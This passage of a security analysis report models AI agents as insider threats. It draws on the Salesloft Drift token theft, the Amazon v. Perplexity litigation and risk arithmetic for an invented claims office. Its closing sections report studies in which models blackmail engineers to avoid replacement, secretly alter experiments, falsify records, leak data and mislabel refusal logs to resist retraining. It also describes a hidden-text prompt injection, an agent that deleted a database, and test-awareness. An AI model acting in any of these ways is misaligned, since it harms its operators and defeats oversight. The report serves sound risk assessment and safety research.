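A large data theft in August 2025 shows how far delegated access can extend. Drift is a chatbot for company websites, owned at the time by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. When a business's administrator approved the connection, Drift received OAuth tokens that let it use that business's Salesforce data without anyone logging in.

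*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and at least 18 August, and searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

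Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, though the attackers may not have taken data from all of them. The companies that confirmed data losses included several security firms, such as Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Cloudflare.

Cloudflare's account, *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025), reports that between 12 and 17 August the attackers copied the text of customer support cases. Customers sometimes paste passwords, keys or logs into such cases. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

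Salesloft's later investigation traced the theft to its GitHub account, which the attackers had entered between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and obtained the customers' tokens there. In a reach graph, the path runs from Salesloft's GitHub account through Drift's cloud environment to each customer's Salesforce records, and from there to any credentials in those records. The path could end at a Cloudflare customer who had never used Drift.

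Cloudflare had delegated access to Drift, and nobody had delegated anything to the attackers. Whether an insider was involved depends on the definition:

| Definition | Drift's connection | The attackers |
|---|---|---|
| By person, as in CISA's and NPSA's wordings | Not an insider, because it is software | Not insiders, because nobody authorised them |
| NIST's entity wording | Arguably an insider once someone used its access in an unapproved way | Not insiders |
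| By access, with "any entity, human or machine" | An insider from the day the customer approved it | Not insiders, but they used an insider's credential |
| Bishop and colleagues' 2010 definition | An insider if it could do more than the customer intended | Insiders, because they had rights in practice that no policy gave them |

As with the defence contractor's agent, defining insiders by access is the most useful approach, because it would have put the Drift connection on each customer's list in advance. The person responsible for the connection could have asked why a website chatbot needed to export the text of old support cases. Okta, which also used Drift, reported that the attackers tried to access its Salesforce records with a stolen token but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

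### Proposals for agent identity

Several groups are working on ways to show a service which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, to cover agents. The design uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do.

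South and colleagues propose letting users describe permissions in ordinary language, which software would translate into precise access rules. They want people to be able to review these rules, since a model could misread the request. The proposal would help the claims office tell the clerk's actions from the agent's. It would have done less for Drift's customers, who already knew they had connected Drift, because a clearer description of the delegation does not stop a thief from using a stolen token.

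NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. NIST asks how organisations should identify agents, handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and keep records that link the agent's actions to a person. The paper focuses on agents that organisations run in their own systems. NIST requests comments on the paper, which sets no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it as it can with PCI DSS.

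The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several relevant drafts. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), proposes naming the agent on the page where the user gives consent and identifying both the user and the agent in the final token. Consent pages now normally name only the application, which may run many agents.

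Two other drafts deal with longer chains. *Transaction Tokens* describes short-lived tokens that carry the user's identity and the details of the request from one internal service to the next, so that a service in the middle can't change this information undetected. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* covers requests that move from one organisation to another. The first organisation's server issues a signed grant, which the second's server exchanges for a token under its own rules.

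Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and a draft lapses after six months unless its writers renew it. A company that builds on a draft may have to change its system later. For now, it is safer to give each agent its own identity and to use RFC 8693, which is already a standard, wherever the services involved support it.

### When the service objects

All these proposals assume that the service's operator agrees to deal with agents. An agent in a web browser does not need that agreement because, as the technology blog Educated Guesswork explains, it acts as the user and works through the site's ordinary links, buttons and forms. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether this is lawful.

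Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a user who wants something from Amazon tells the assistant what to find. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's device carries out the instructions, and Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon directly.

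Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to identify Comet openly. The dispute was partly about the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends with each request. A string identifying Comet would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Without one, the arrangement is close to impersonation, because Amazon sees what appears to be an ordinary customer.

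Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's assistant broke the CFAA, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. She issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. Perplexity appealed.

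Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what Amazon must prove to win a claim under the CFAA: that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond it, obtained information, and thereby caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The deciding question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

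The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On that reading, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

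The judges distinguished an earlier case that seemed to favour Amazon, in which Facebook sued Power Ventures and the same court held the company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. They reasoned that the earlier decision was mainly about authorization and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. A closer case involved a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. Comet's assistant was more active than the extension, but in neither case did the company's own servers communicate directly with the website.

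The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA, which carries criminal penalties, could make criminals of Amazon customers who merely use an AI browser. Courts generally interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, which supported the narrower reading.

The judges limited the ruling to access under the CFAA on the facts before them, and wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A company whose own servers log in to a customer's account could get a different result. The ruling also does not establish a right for customers to use agents on Amazon. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

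Those terms could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which LinkedIn had trouble using the CFAA against hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn later won by relying on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He notes that people can't research the terms of every site they visit, but also that Amazon had made its objection very clear and that services need ways to keep out hostile traffic.

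On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then relied more heavily on contract law. Its amended complaint accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says shared information goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it.

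In the latest ruling, a federal trial judge in California removed some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Amazon has not yet proved these claims. The appeals ruling depended on which machine contacted Amazon, so any technical difference between versions of Comet could matter. At a November hearing, the judge had also indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*.

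In the states the Ninth Circuit covers, a developer probably does not break the CFAA when a customer uses an agent like Comet's on their own device. The customer may still break a contract with the service, and the service may block the agent. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit can rule differently.

The case also makes a policy gap harder to measure, because the user and the service can intend different access for the same account. If a customer asks Comet to buy a kettle, the purchase is within the access the customer meant to give, but Amazon's policy is that the assistant should have no access at all. A threat model should record both policies when an agent works on somebody else's system. For instance, if the claims office's agent looks up repair costs on a garage's website, the clerk's permission does not establish that the garage allows it, and the office may itself be breaching the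 garage's terms.

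## Estimating likelihood when the actor has no human motive

The reach calculation shows that the claims office's AI agent could delete every claim file, but not how likely this is in a given year. When the actor is a person, analysts usually judge likelihood by considering motive, alongside means and opportunity. Reach covers opportunity and most of the means. Motive distinguishes a clerk who sells customers' details from colleagues who could do the same but never will.

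### How motive enters an assessment of people

Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a widely used account of how an employee becomes dangerous. The path starts with personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary. Stressors such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review then add pressure. Next comes concerning behaviour that colleagues can see, such as arguments or security violations. Finally, the organisation responds poorly, for example by ignoring the behaviour or handling it so roughly that it makes matters worse. The risk rises as these factors accumulate, and good management can take someone off the path at any point.

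In one of the case studies behind the model, 92 percent of spies had been through at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In another, on critical infrastructure systems, dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of the sabotage. One dismissed chief information officer hacked his old company several years later because, he said, its security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way.

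These figures describe known offenders, but an analyst has to estimate how likely a current employee is to offend. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, ten of whom will leak secrets. Nine of the ten have had a bad experience at work, but so have 3,000 of the others. An employee who has had one therefore has a 9 in 3,009 chance of being a leaker, or about 0.3 percent. That is three times the average for the agency but still very small. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with these characteristics ever act, so their model is more useful for deciding whom to help than for estimating a probability.

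Very little of the path applies to an AI agent, which has no debts or bereavements. The organisation's response still matters, because inattention can be as dangerous with an agent as with a disgruntled engineer. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* recounts a story that Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast told at a 2026 conference. An employee let an agent use their credentials to gather research data. The agent copied the organisation's entire online file store to an outside storage account, and it kept running after the employee left because the IT department had not disabled the employee's account.

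### NIST's threat classes

NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) has a method for estimating likelihood that also works for events without a motive. The guide sorts threat sources into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations and states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers | Capability, intent and targeting |
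| Accidental | Mistakes that individuals make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, software or environmental controls because of ageing, lack of resources or abnormal conditions | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure | Range of effects |

The analyst bases the likelihood of an attack by an adversary on the three ratings, and the likelihood of events in the other classes on historical evidence and other data. In every case the analyst then estimates how likely the event is to do harm once it has begun, and combines the two estimates. Insiders appear by name only in the adversarial class.

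An AI agent fits none of the classes well. The intent scale has no rating for an actor without hostile intent, since even its lowest score, zero, describes an adversary who wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems and doesn't care about getting caught. The accidental class is for mistakes by individuals. The structural class includes software, but it covers failures caused by ageing, running out of memory or abnormal conditions. An agent can attach the wrong drawing to an email while working normally, and it might handle the same request correctly tomorrow.

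Putting the agent in the structural class anyway would not help much. The range of effects describes how much of the organisation an event would affect, which the office already knows from what the agent can reach. The office would have to estimate likelihood from the agent's history, which may be short if the supplier replaced the underlying model last month.

NIST expects organisations to adapt the guide to their own circumstances, and one of its examples suggests how. In that example, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Estimating the likelihood of each cause requires a different kind of evidence. The claims office can likewise estimate a separate likelihood for each possible cause of a leak of claim files.

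### Malice is a minority cause among people too

Most insider incidents don't involve malice, even when all the insiders are human. According to Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), negligent employees caused 53 percent of incidents, malicious insiders caused 27 percent, and thieves with stolen credentials caused 20 percent. DTEX, which sells products for managing insider risk, sponsored the survey. Its *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) says the researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one serious insider event.

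Some press coverage, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, presents these percentages as shares of cost instead of shares of incidents. The underlying averages don't quite match either reading. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) reports an average of 13.8 negligent incidents, 6.3 malicious ones and 5.3 credential thefts per organisation, or 54, 25 and 21 percent. The costs were $10.3 million, $4.7 million and $4.5 million, or 53, 24 and 23 percent. The incident shares are the closer match, and the institute's own summary uses that reading. Malice accounts for roughly a quarter in every case.

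The true share may be higher, because malicious insiders, unlike most careless ones, try to hide. The claims office also can't use the survey to estimate how likely an incident is, because the survey left out organisations with no incidents and counted incidents per organisation rather than per account.

It is unclear how the survey's respondents would have classified a mistake by an AI agent. According to DTEX, 19 percent of the organisations classed agents as equivalent to human insiders. In the Trellix survey, 78 percent included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. The questions were different, and a company could answer yes to one and no to the other. Some agents' mistakes may therefore be counted as employee negligence, and others may be missing from the figures.

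### Four causes in place of motive

ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat* says that AI systems "do not need motive to create catastrophic outcomes" if they have excessive permissions. This is true, but an analyst can't estimate likelihood from permissions alone. For years, the office's backup account has been able to delete 200,000 files, and it has never done so. Instead of motive, the analyst can consider four causes of harm: a stolen credential, manipulation through input, error or misconfiguration, and pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

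If a thief steals the agent's credential, the thief has the motive, and the agent need not be running. The analyst can use NIST's ratings of capability, intent and targeting for the thief, as for any other criminal. The analyst can also look at how many copies of the credential exist, how long it stays valid and how often thieves have stolen similar ones. If the office has 50 comparable credentials and has about one stolen each year, a reasonable starting estimate is 0.02 thefts a year for each credential.

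Manipulation through input also begins with a person who has a motive, but that person needs no credential. Juncker, quoted by TechTarget, described an email with white text hidden on a white background. The text, written for any AI tool that read it, described the message as harmless and included instructions to collect financial information from the inbox and send it to an outside address. The likelihood depends on how many such messages arrive and how often one works. If the claims office receives five a year and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent.

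An error or misconfiguration requires no motive. In another of Juncker's stories, a company gave its marketing agents all its customer data and let them work unsupervised. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors on messages. The analyst can estimate the likelihood of such errors from logs and tests. If the claims agent makes a serious mistake once in 20,000 tasks and does 2,000 tasks a year, the probability of at least one serious mistake in a year is about 0.10.

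The remaining cause is the hardest to estimate. An agent's training or instructions may lead it to work towards a result that its owner would reject. The agent that copied the whole file store might be an example, or it might just have interpreted "gather research data" too broadly. A series of steps towards the same result would suggest an unintended goal, because errors tend to have no particular direction. One incident is rarely enough to show which it was. The office has no history on which to base an estimate, so its analyst guesses 0.005.

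A clerk who tells an AI agent to collect customers' details so she can sell them is an ordinary human insider with a new tool, so that risk belongs in the estimate for the clerk.

### Martin and Mercer's five variables

Martin and Mercer describe insiders, human or AI, by five characteristics. Intentionality is how deliberately the insider does harm. External influence is how much somebody else directs or manipulates the insider, and covertness is how well the insider hides. Timing is whether the tendency to do harm began before or after the insider joined, and access is what the insider can legitimately reach.

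Access is the same for all four causes, because it depends on the agent's permissions. The other variables separate the causes fairly well:

| Cause | Intentionality | External influence | Covertness | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The thief's | Complete | High, because the log shows a valid account | Usually after deployment |
| Manipulation through input | The writer's | Strong | High if the text is hidden | When the agent reads the text |
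| Error or misconfiguration | None | None | Low, if anyone is looking | Often after a change |
| Unintended goal | In dispute | None | Unknown | Possibly before deployment |

The analyst can use the timing column to decide when to check. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned harmful after they were hired, so a clean record at recruitment is not enough. An AI system can also change after deployment, such as when it encounters new data. Well-meaning developers may gradually alter its instructions until it behaves differently, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". The claims office should therefore redo its estimate whenever the supplier updates the model or somebody edits the standing instructions.

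Because insiders can act covertly, a lack of recorded incidents is less reassuring. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations mistake an absence of evidence for evidence that nothing is happening. They expect AI insiders to be even harder to detect, and point out that a model's training data may have included every known insider case. They offer no evidence that any model has used that material to avoid detection.

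The variables also overlap, as Martin and Mercer acknowledge. Covertness suggests some deception, which suggests some intention. An analyst who added up scores for the variables would count the same thing twice. The table works better as a list of things to find out about each cause.

### Whether an agent's goals amount to intent

The table entry reads "in dispute" because specialists disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. Martin and Mercer are willing to attribute intentionality to a language model, and they locate it in the model's design, its instructions, or emergent behaviour that neither the designers nor the users foresaw. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that misleading output "does not signify deceitful intent or scheming", because language models have no consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They also hold that a model neither knows nor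 cares whether its statements are true.

In one experiment, a model traded shares on an inside tip. One explanation is that management's disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its goal of making money. This explanation attributes a goal to the model without attributing intent, and the goal is what matters for a risk estimate. If an analyst knows that the model keeps choosing whatever brings in more money, they can predict much of its behaviour without settling whether it is conscious.

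However, people easily see goals where there are none. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm explains little about the thermostat. A model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence of a goal, because the model produces it by statistical prediction, like all its other text. Martin and Mercer concede that people's explanations of their own decisions may be just as inaccurate. This weakens the argument from consciousness, since an investigator can only infer a clerk's intentions from what she does.

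Even so, inferences about the clerk are safer, because more than a century of research in psychology and other fields supports them. No comparable body of research exists for AI systems. An analyst who treats an agent as a scheming employee is applying conclusions about people that may not hold for AI.

The US definition of the insider threat doesn't depend on intent because, as Pistillo and colleagues emphasise, it covers harm that an insider does unwittingly. It is harder to estimate likelihood without considering intent, because somebody who intends harm, unlike a fire or a typing error, will look for another way in when the first is closed.

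### Testing whether the actor adapts

That difference can be observed, which makes it more useful than the argument about consciousness. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries' responses to security measures, such as waiting, choosing a less protected target, putting in more resources or changing their method.

Threat shifting affects how much a control reduces risk. Suppose claim files could leave the office by email, by upload or on paper, and each route has a 0.01 chance of a leak each year, so the total chance is roughly 0.03. Blocking email lowers the total to about 0.02 if the leaks are accidental, but the total stays close to 0.03 if they come from a thief who switches to uploading. An analyst who treats an adaptive actor's leaks as accidental will therefore overestimate the benefit of any control that blocks only some routes.

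The office can test its agent on a copy of the claims system that contains invented files. The tester gives the agent a normal task, blocks the obvious way of doing it and records what the agent does. The agent may stop and report the problem, repeat the same failed call until it reaches its limit, or find another way to do the task.

Sometimes the office wants the agent to find another way, such as using a second printer when the first runs out of paper. The tester therefore has to distinguish obstacles, which the office wants the agent to overcome, from limits, which it wants the agent to respect. An agent that is refused a medical file and then gets its contents through the letter service has bypassed a limit. The analyst should then estimate that risk as if the agent were an adversary, counting every route still open to it, regardless of what, if anything, the agent intended.

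The PocketOS agent chose to delete a database to get past mismatched credentials, but nothing in the published account suggests that it wanted to harm the company.

The result of the test also depends on the cause. A thief with the agent's credential will adapt even if the agent never does, and the writer of a hidden instruction can reword it and send it again. A wrong setting stays wrong until somebody corrects it, so the methods for accidents are adequate for that cause. The test is most informative about unintended goals, because the analyst has no person whose behaviour could be studied instead.

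An agent that respects ten limits in a test may still bypass an eleventh. A newer model may find ways around limits that the old one missed, so the office has to repeat the test after each update. The results are useful only if the agent behaves in the test roughly as it will at work.

### What testing before deployment can rule out

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes two kinds of hidden threat for which that last assumption fails. In "drift", an agent's behaviour changes gradually as it works in a biased environment, which only monitoring over hundreds of sessions would reveal. In a "dormant" threat, training leaves something harmful in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) that has no effect until a trigger occurs. The survey calls exhaustive detection before deployment "computationally intractable" because the number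 of possible triggers is unlimited.

This argument is sound, but it rules out only exhaustive testing. Nobody can try every trigger, so no set of tests can prove that a model has none, but testers may still find some. Martin and Mercer mention models that researchers trained to change their behaviour on a certain date. A tester who set the computer's clock forward might well catch one of these.

The argument also fits a planted trigger better than it fits a model whose training merely went wrong. The second kind of model may have no trigger, so its bad behaviour could appear in an ordinary test. With drift, the problem does not exist yet when the tests take place. The survey reports that none of the benchmarks it covers tests for drift or dormant threats. Its claim is therefore about what tests could do in principle, and it found no measurement of how often they would succeed.

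For ordinary errors, a tester can use a run of tasks without failures to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If *n* test tasks produce no failures, and the tasks are typical of the agent's work, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the claims agent makes fewer than one serious mistake in 20,000 tasks, the office would need about 60,000 tasks without one. Testing a clerk this much would be impractical, but Martin and Mercer point out that models can repeat tasks indefinitely and that automated tests run very quickly.

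If there is a dormant trigger, the test tasks are not typical because they don't contain it, so even a million clean results would not show what happens when it appears. Testing can therefore give the office a fairly good estimate of the likelihood of error, but the figure of 0.005 for an unintended goal is still close to a guess.

### The invented office's expected exposures

A guess may be good enough if the decision doesn't depend on it. To check whether it does, the analyst multiplies each cause's yearly probability by the number of files it would expose. The thief and the agent with an unintended goal might copy everything. An agent following a hidden instruction might collect 20,000 files before its session ends, and an error might send out one batch of 2,000. The last column shows the result if the office gives the agent its own account, limited to the clerk's 400 files.

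| Cause (invented figures) | Yearly probability | Files exposed | Expected exposures a year | With a 400-file limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | 0.02 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Manipulation through input | 0.05 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Error or misconfiguration | 0.10 | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Unintended goal | 0.005 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **6,200** | **70** |

If cause *i* has probability *pᵢ* and would expose *nᵢ* files, the expected number of exposed files is the sum of *pᵢnᵢ*. With a limit of *L* files, *nᵢ* becomes the smaller of *nᵢ* and *L*. All four causes would expose more than 400 files, and their probabilities sum to 0.175, so a limit of 400 makes the expected number 400 × 0.175, or 70.

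Now suppose the guess for the unintended goal was ten times too low, and the true figure is 0.05. The total without the limit rises from 6,200 to 15,200, but with the limit it rises only from 70 to 88. The office should impose the limit in either case. Even if the agent were certain to pursue an unintended goal every year, the total with the limit would be 468, still far below 6,200. People who disagree about whether AI agents scheme could therefore still agree to impose the limit.

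The total is an average that hardly any actual year would match. If the causes are independent, the office has about an 83 percent chance of no incidents in a given year and about a 2.5 percent chance of losing all 200,000 files. NIST also warns that subjective judgements hidden in a calculation make it less rigorous, and suggests ranges as one way to show the uncertainty. Changing one probability tenfold is a crude way to do this, but it shows which decisions depend on the guess.

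### When the guess matters after all

The limit is an easy choice only because the calculation assumes that it works. Suppose an agent with an unintended goal has a 1 in 10 chance of getting round the limit and reaching all 200,000 files, perhaps through a script that a backup account runs. The expected total with the limit is then about 170 if the goal has a probability of 0.005, and about 1,090 if it has a probability of 0.05. The guessed probability of the goal now changes the expected total more than sixfold. The adaptation test therefore comes before the arithmetic, and the analyst has to recalculate the agent's reach after imposing the limit.

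The guess also affects what the office decides to fix first. With the original figures, a stolen credential accounts for 4,000 of the 6,200 expected exposures, so protecting the credential looks like the best use of money. If the unintended goal has a probability of 0.05, it accounts for 10,000 of the 15,200 expected exposures, and protecting the credential would leave most of the risk in place.

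Counting files can also mislead. One of the clerk's 400 claims might belong to a politician or a witness in hiding, and its disclosure could do more harm than the loss of 10,000 routine claims for broken windscreens. If the agent could also approve payments, a limit on file access would not reduce the risk of fraud.

Some jobs can't be done with narrow access. An agent that searches for fraud may have to compare all 200,000 claims, because the same false invoice could turn up in any of them. The office must then choose between giving the agent broad access and not using one, and to choose sensibly it needs some idea of how likely each cause is.

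A limit on the agent can also change the probabilities. If the limit makes the agent useless for part of the clerk's work, she may give the agent her own password, and the calculation will then apply to an account that the agent no longer uses.

### Fifty agents with the same weakness

The last complication is the number of agents. Suppose the office runs 50, and each has a 0.02 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, and the chance that all 50 fail is small enough to ignore.

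If every failure has a single shared cause, however, there is a 98 percent chance that no agent fails in a given year and a 2 percent chance that all 50 fail together. The average is one failure a year in both cases, so an analyst who reports only the average will miss the difference.

| Source of the risk (invented figures) | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|
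| Entirely independent | 64% | Almost zero |
| Half independent, half shared | 40% | 1% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

Shared failures also reduce the benefit of narrow access limits. If 50 agents can each read a different set of 400 files, a failure in one agent exposes 400 files, but a failure shared by all of them exposes 20,000. NIST says more generally that several risks occurring together can do more harm than an organisation planned for when it assessed them separately, and advises looking for links between them.

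Each of the four causes can affect many agents. If fifty agents use one service account, a single theft of that account affects them all. A hidden instruction in a form letter may reach all fifty in one morning, and an administrator can send a wrong setting to every agent at once. Agents that run on the same model may also have the same unintended goal. Human employees have some causes in common too, such as redundancies that anger a whole department, but fifty clerks are very unlikely to react in exactly the same way on the same day.

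A clean record is therefore much better evidence against independent failures than against shared ones. If the 50 agents failed independently, the chance of ten years without an incident would be about 1 in 24,000, so an office with such a record could safely conclude that its estimate was too high. If a single cause made all 50 fail together, the chance would be 82 percent, and the office could learn almost nothing from the same record. Before multiplying the estimate for one agent by 50, the analyst should use the inventory to group the agents by model, supplier, account and standing instructions, and estimate the chance of a failure in each group as a whole.

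## What tests and incidents show about AI agents with legitimate access

The claims office's analyst guessed that its agent had a 0.005 chance each year of pursuing a goal nobody intended. Since 2025, researchers have run tests that provoke this kind of behaviour, and AI companies have disclosed cases in which their agents broke into real organisations. These tests and incidents show that the chance is above zero and identify some conditions that raise it. They don't yet provide a figure to replace the analyst's guess, mainly because nobody has published a count of how often agents do ordinary work without trouble.

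### The blackmail study of 2025

The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*, a study that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, underlie most AI agents.) The researchers placed each model in a simulated company and gave it a goal and access to company email. They then pressured it with a plan to replace it and a conflict between the company's plans and its goal. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, describes an earlier form of the scenario, in which emails also implied that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair, which the model could threaten to reveal.

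Anthropic tested 16 models. When models faced replacement and their assigned goals conflicted with the company's, leading models from several developers used blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs, according to VentureBeat. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to a death.

The model was an insider under a definition based on access, because the fictional company had given it access to the mailbox. An unintended goal fits best among the four causes in the analyst's estimate. Nobody had stolen the model's credential or planted instructions in its input.

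The rates apply only to models with very few choices. Anthropic acknowledged that it had artificially limited the options so that a model had to either do harm or fail at its goal. A clerk who learns she is about to lose her job has other options, such as complaining, asking for a meeting or looking for another job.

The scenario also reads like fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even if this explanation is right, the behaviour could still do harm, because a real mailbox can also contain a dismissal, a threat and an affair, and an agent that continued the story there would have real access.

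### What a perfect score is worth

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test, compared with up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

The result of zero is weak evidence about Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had trained them on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues say no other released models had this training. It lowered both models' misbehaviour scores on the test, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

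They instead trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. In experiments with Sonnet 4, this reduced harmful behaviour about as much as the best training on near-copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Examples of good behaviour alone cut the rate of harmful actions from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also discussed the reasons cut it to 3 percent. A zero rate of harmful actions is better evidence when a model is trained this way, because the training material did not resemble the test.

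Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In its report on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from a suite of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations. Researchers later suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

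### The successor tests of 2026

The original scenario is now well known, so new scenarios are more informative. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from six companies. In three simulated workplaces, they ran each model they tested 20 times, and another AI model classified the results.

| Simulated workplace | Behaviour counted | Highest result | Lowest result |
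|---|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory runs an experiment the agent has objected to | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Ten models, none |
| A company founder hides a payment from investors | Changing records to conceal evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| An AI laboratory publishes a misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | Six models, none |

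The founder's case belongs in the estimate for the person, because the agent changed the records at his request. A threat model should also separate secret changes from open ones. In the first workplace, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Stopping a payment run can do harm even if the agent reports it, but the report lets somebody restart the payments the same morning.

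In a fourth scenario, models labelled records of another AI system's behaviour. The system had refused an instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train the refusal out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of cases. When told that the label would have the opposite effect, it mislabelled the same records in 16.7 percent of cases. Companies increasingly use AI models to search their agents' logs for misconduct, so such mislabelling could also distort incident counts.

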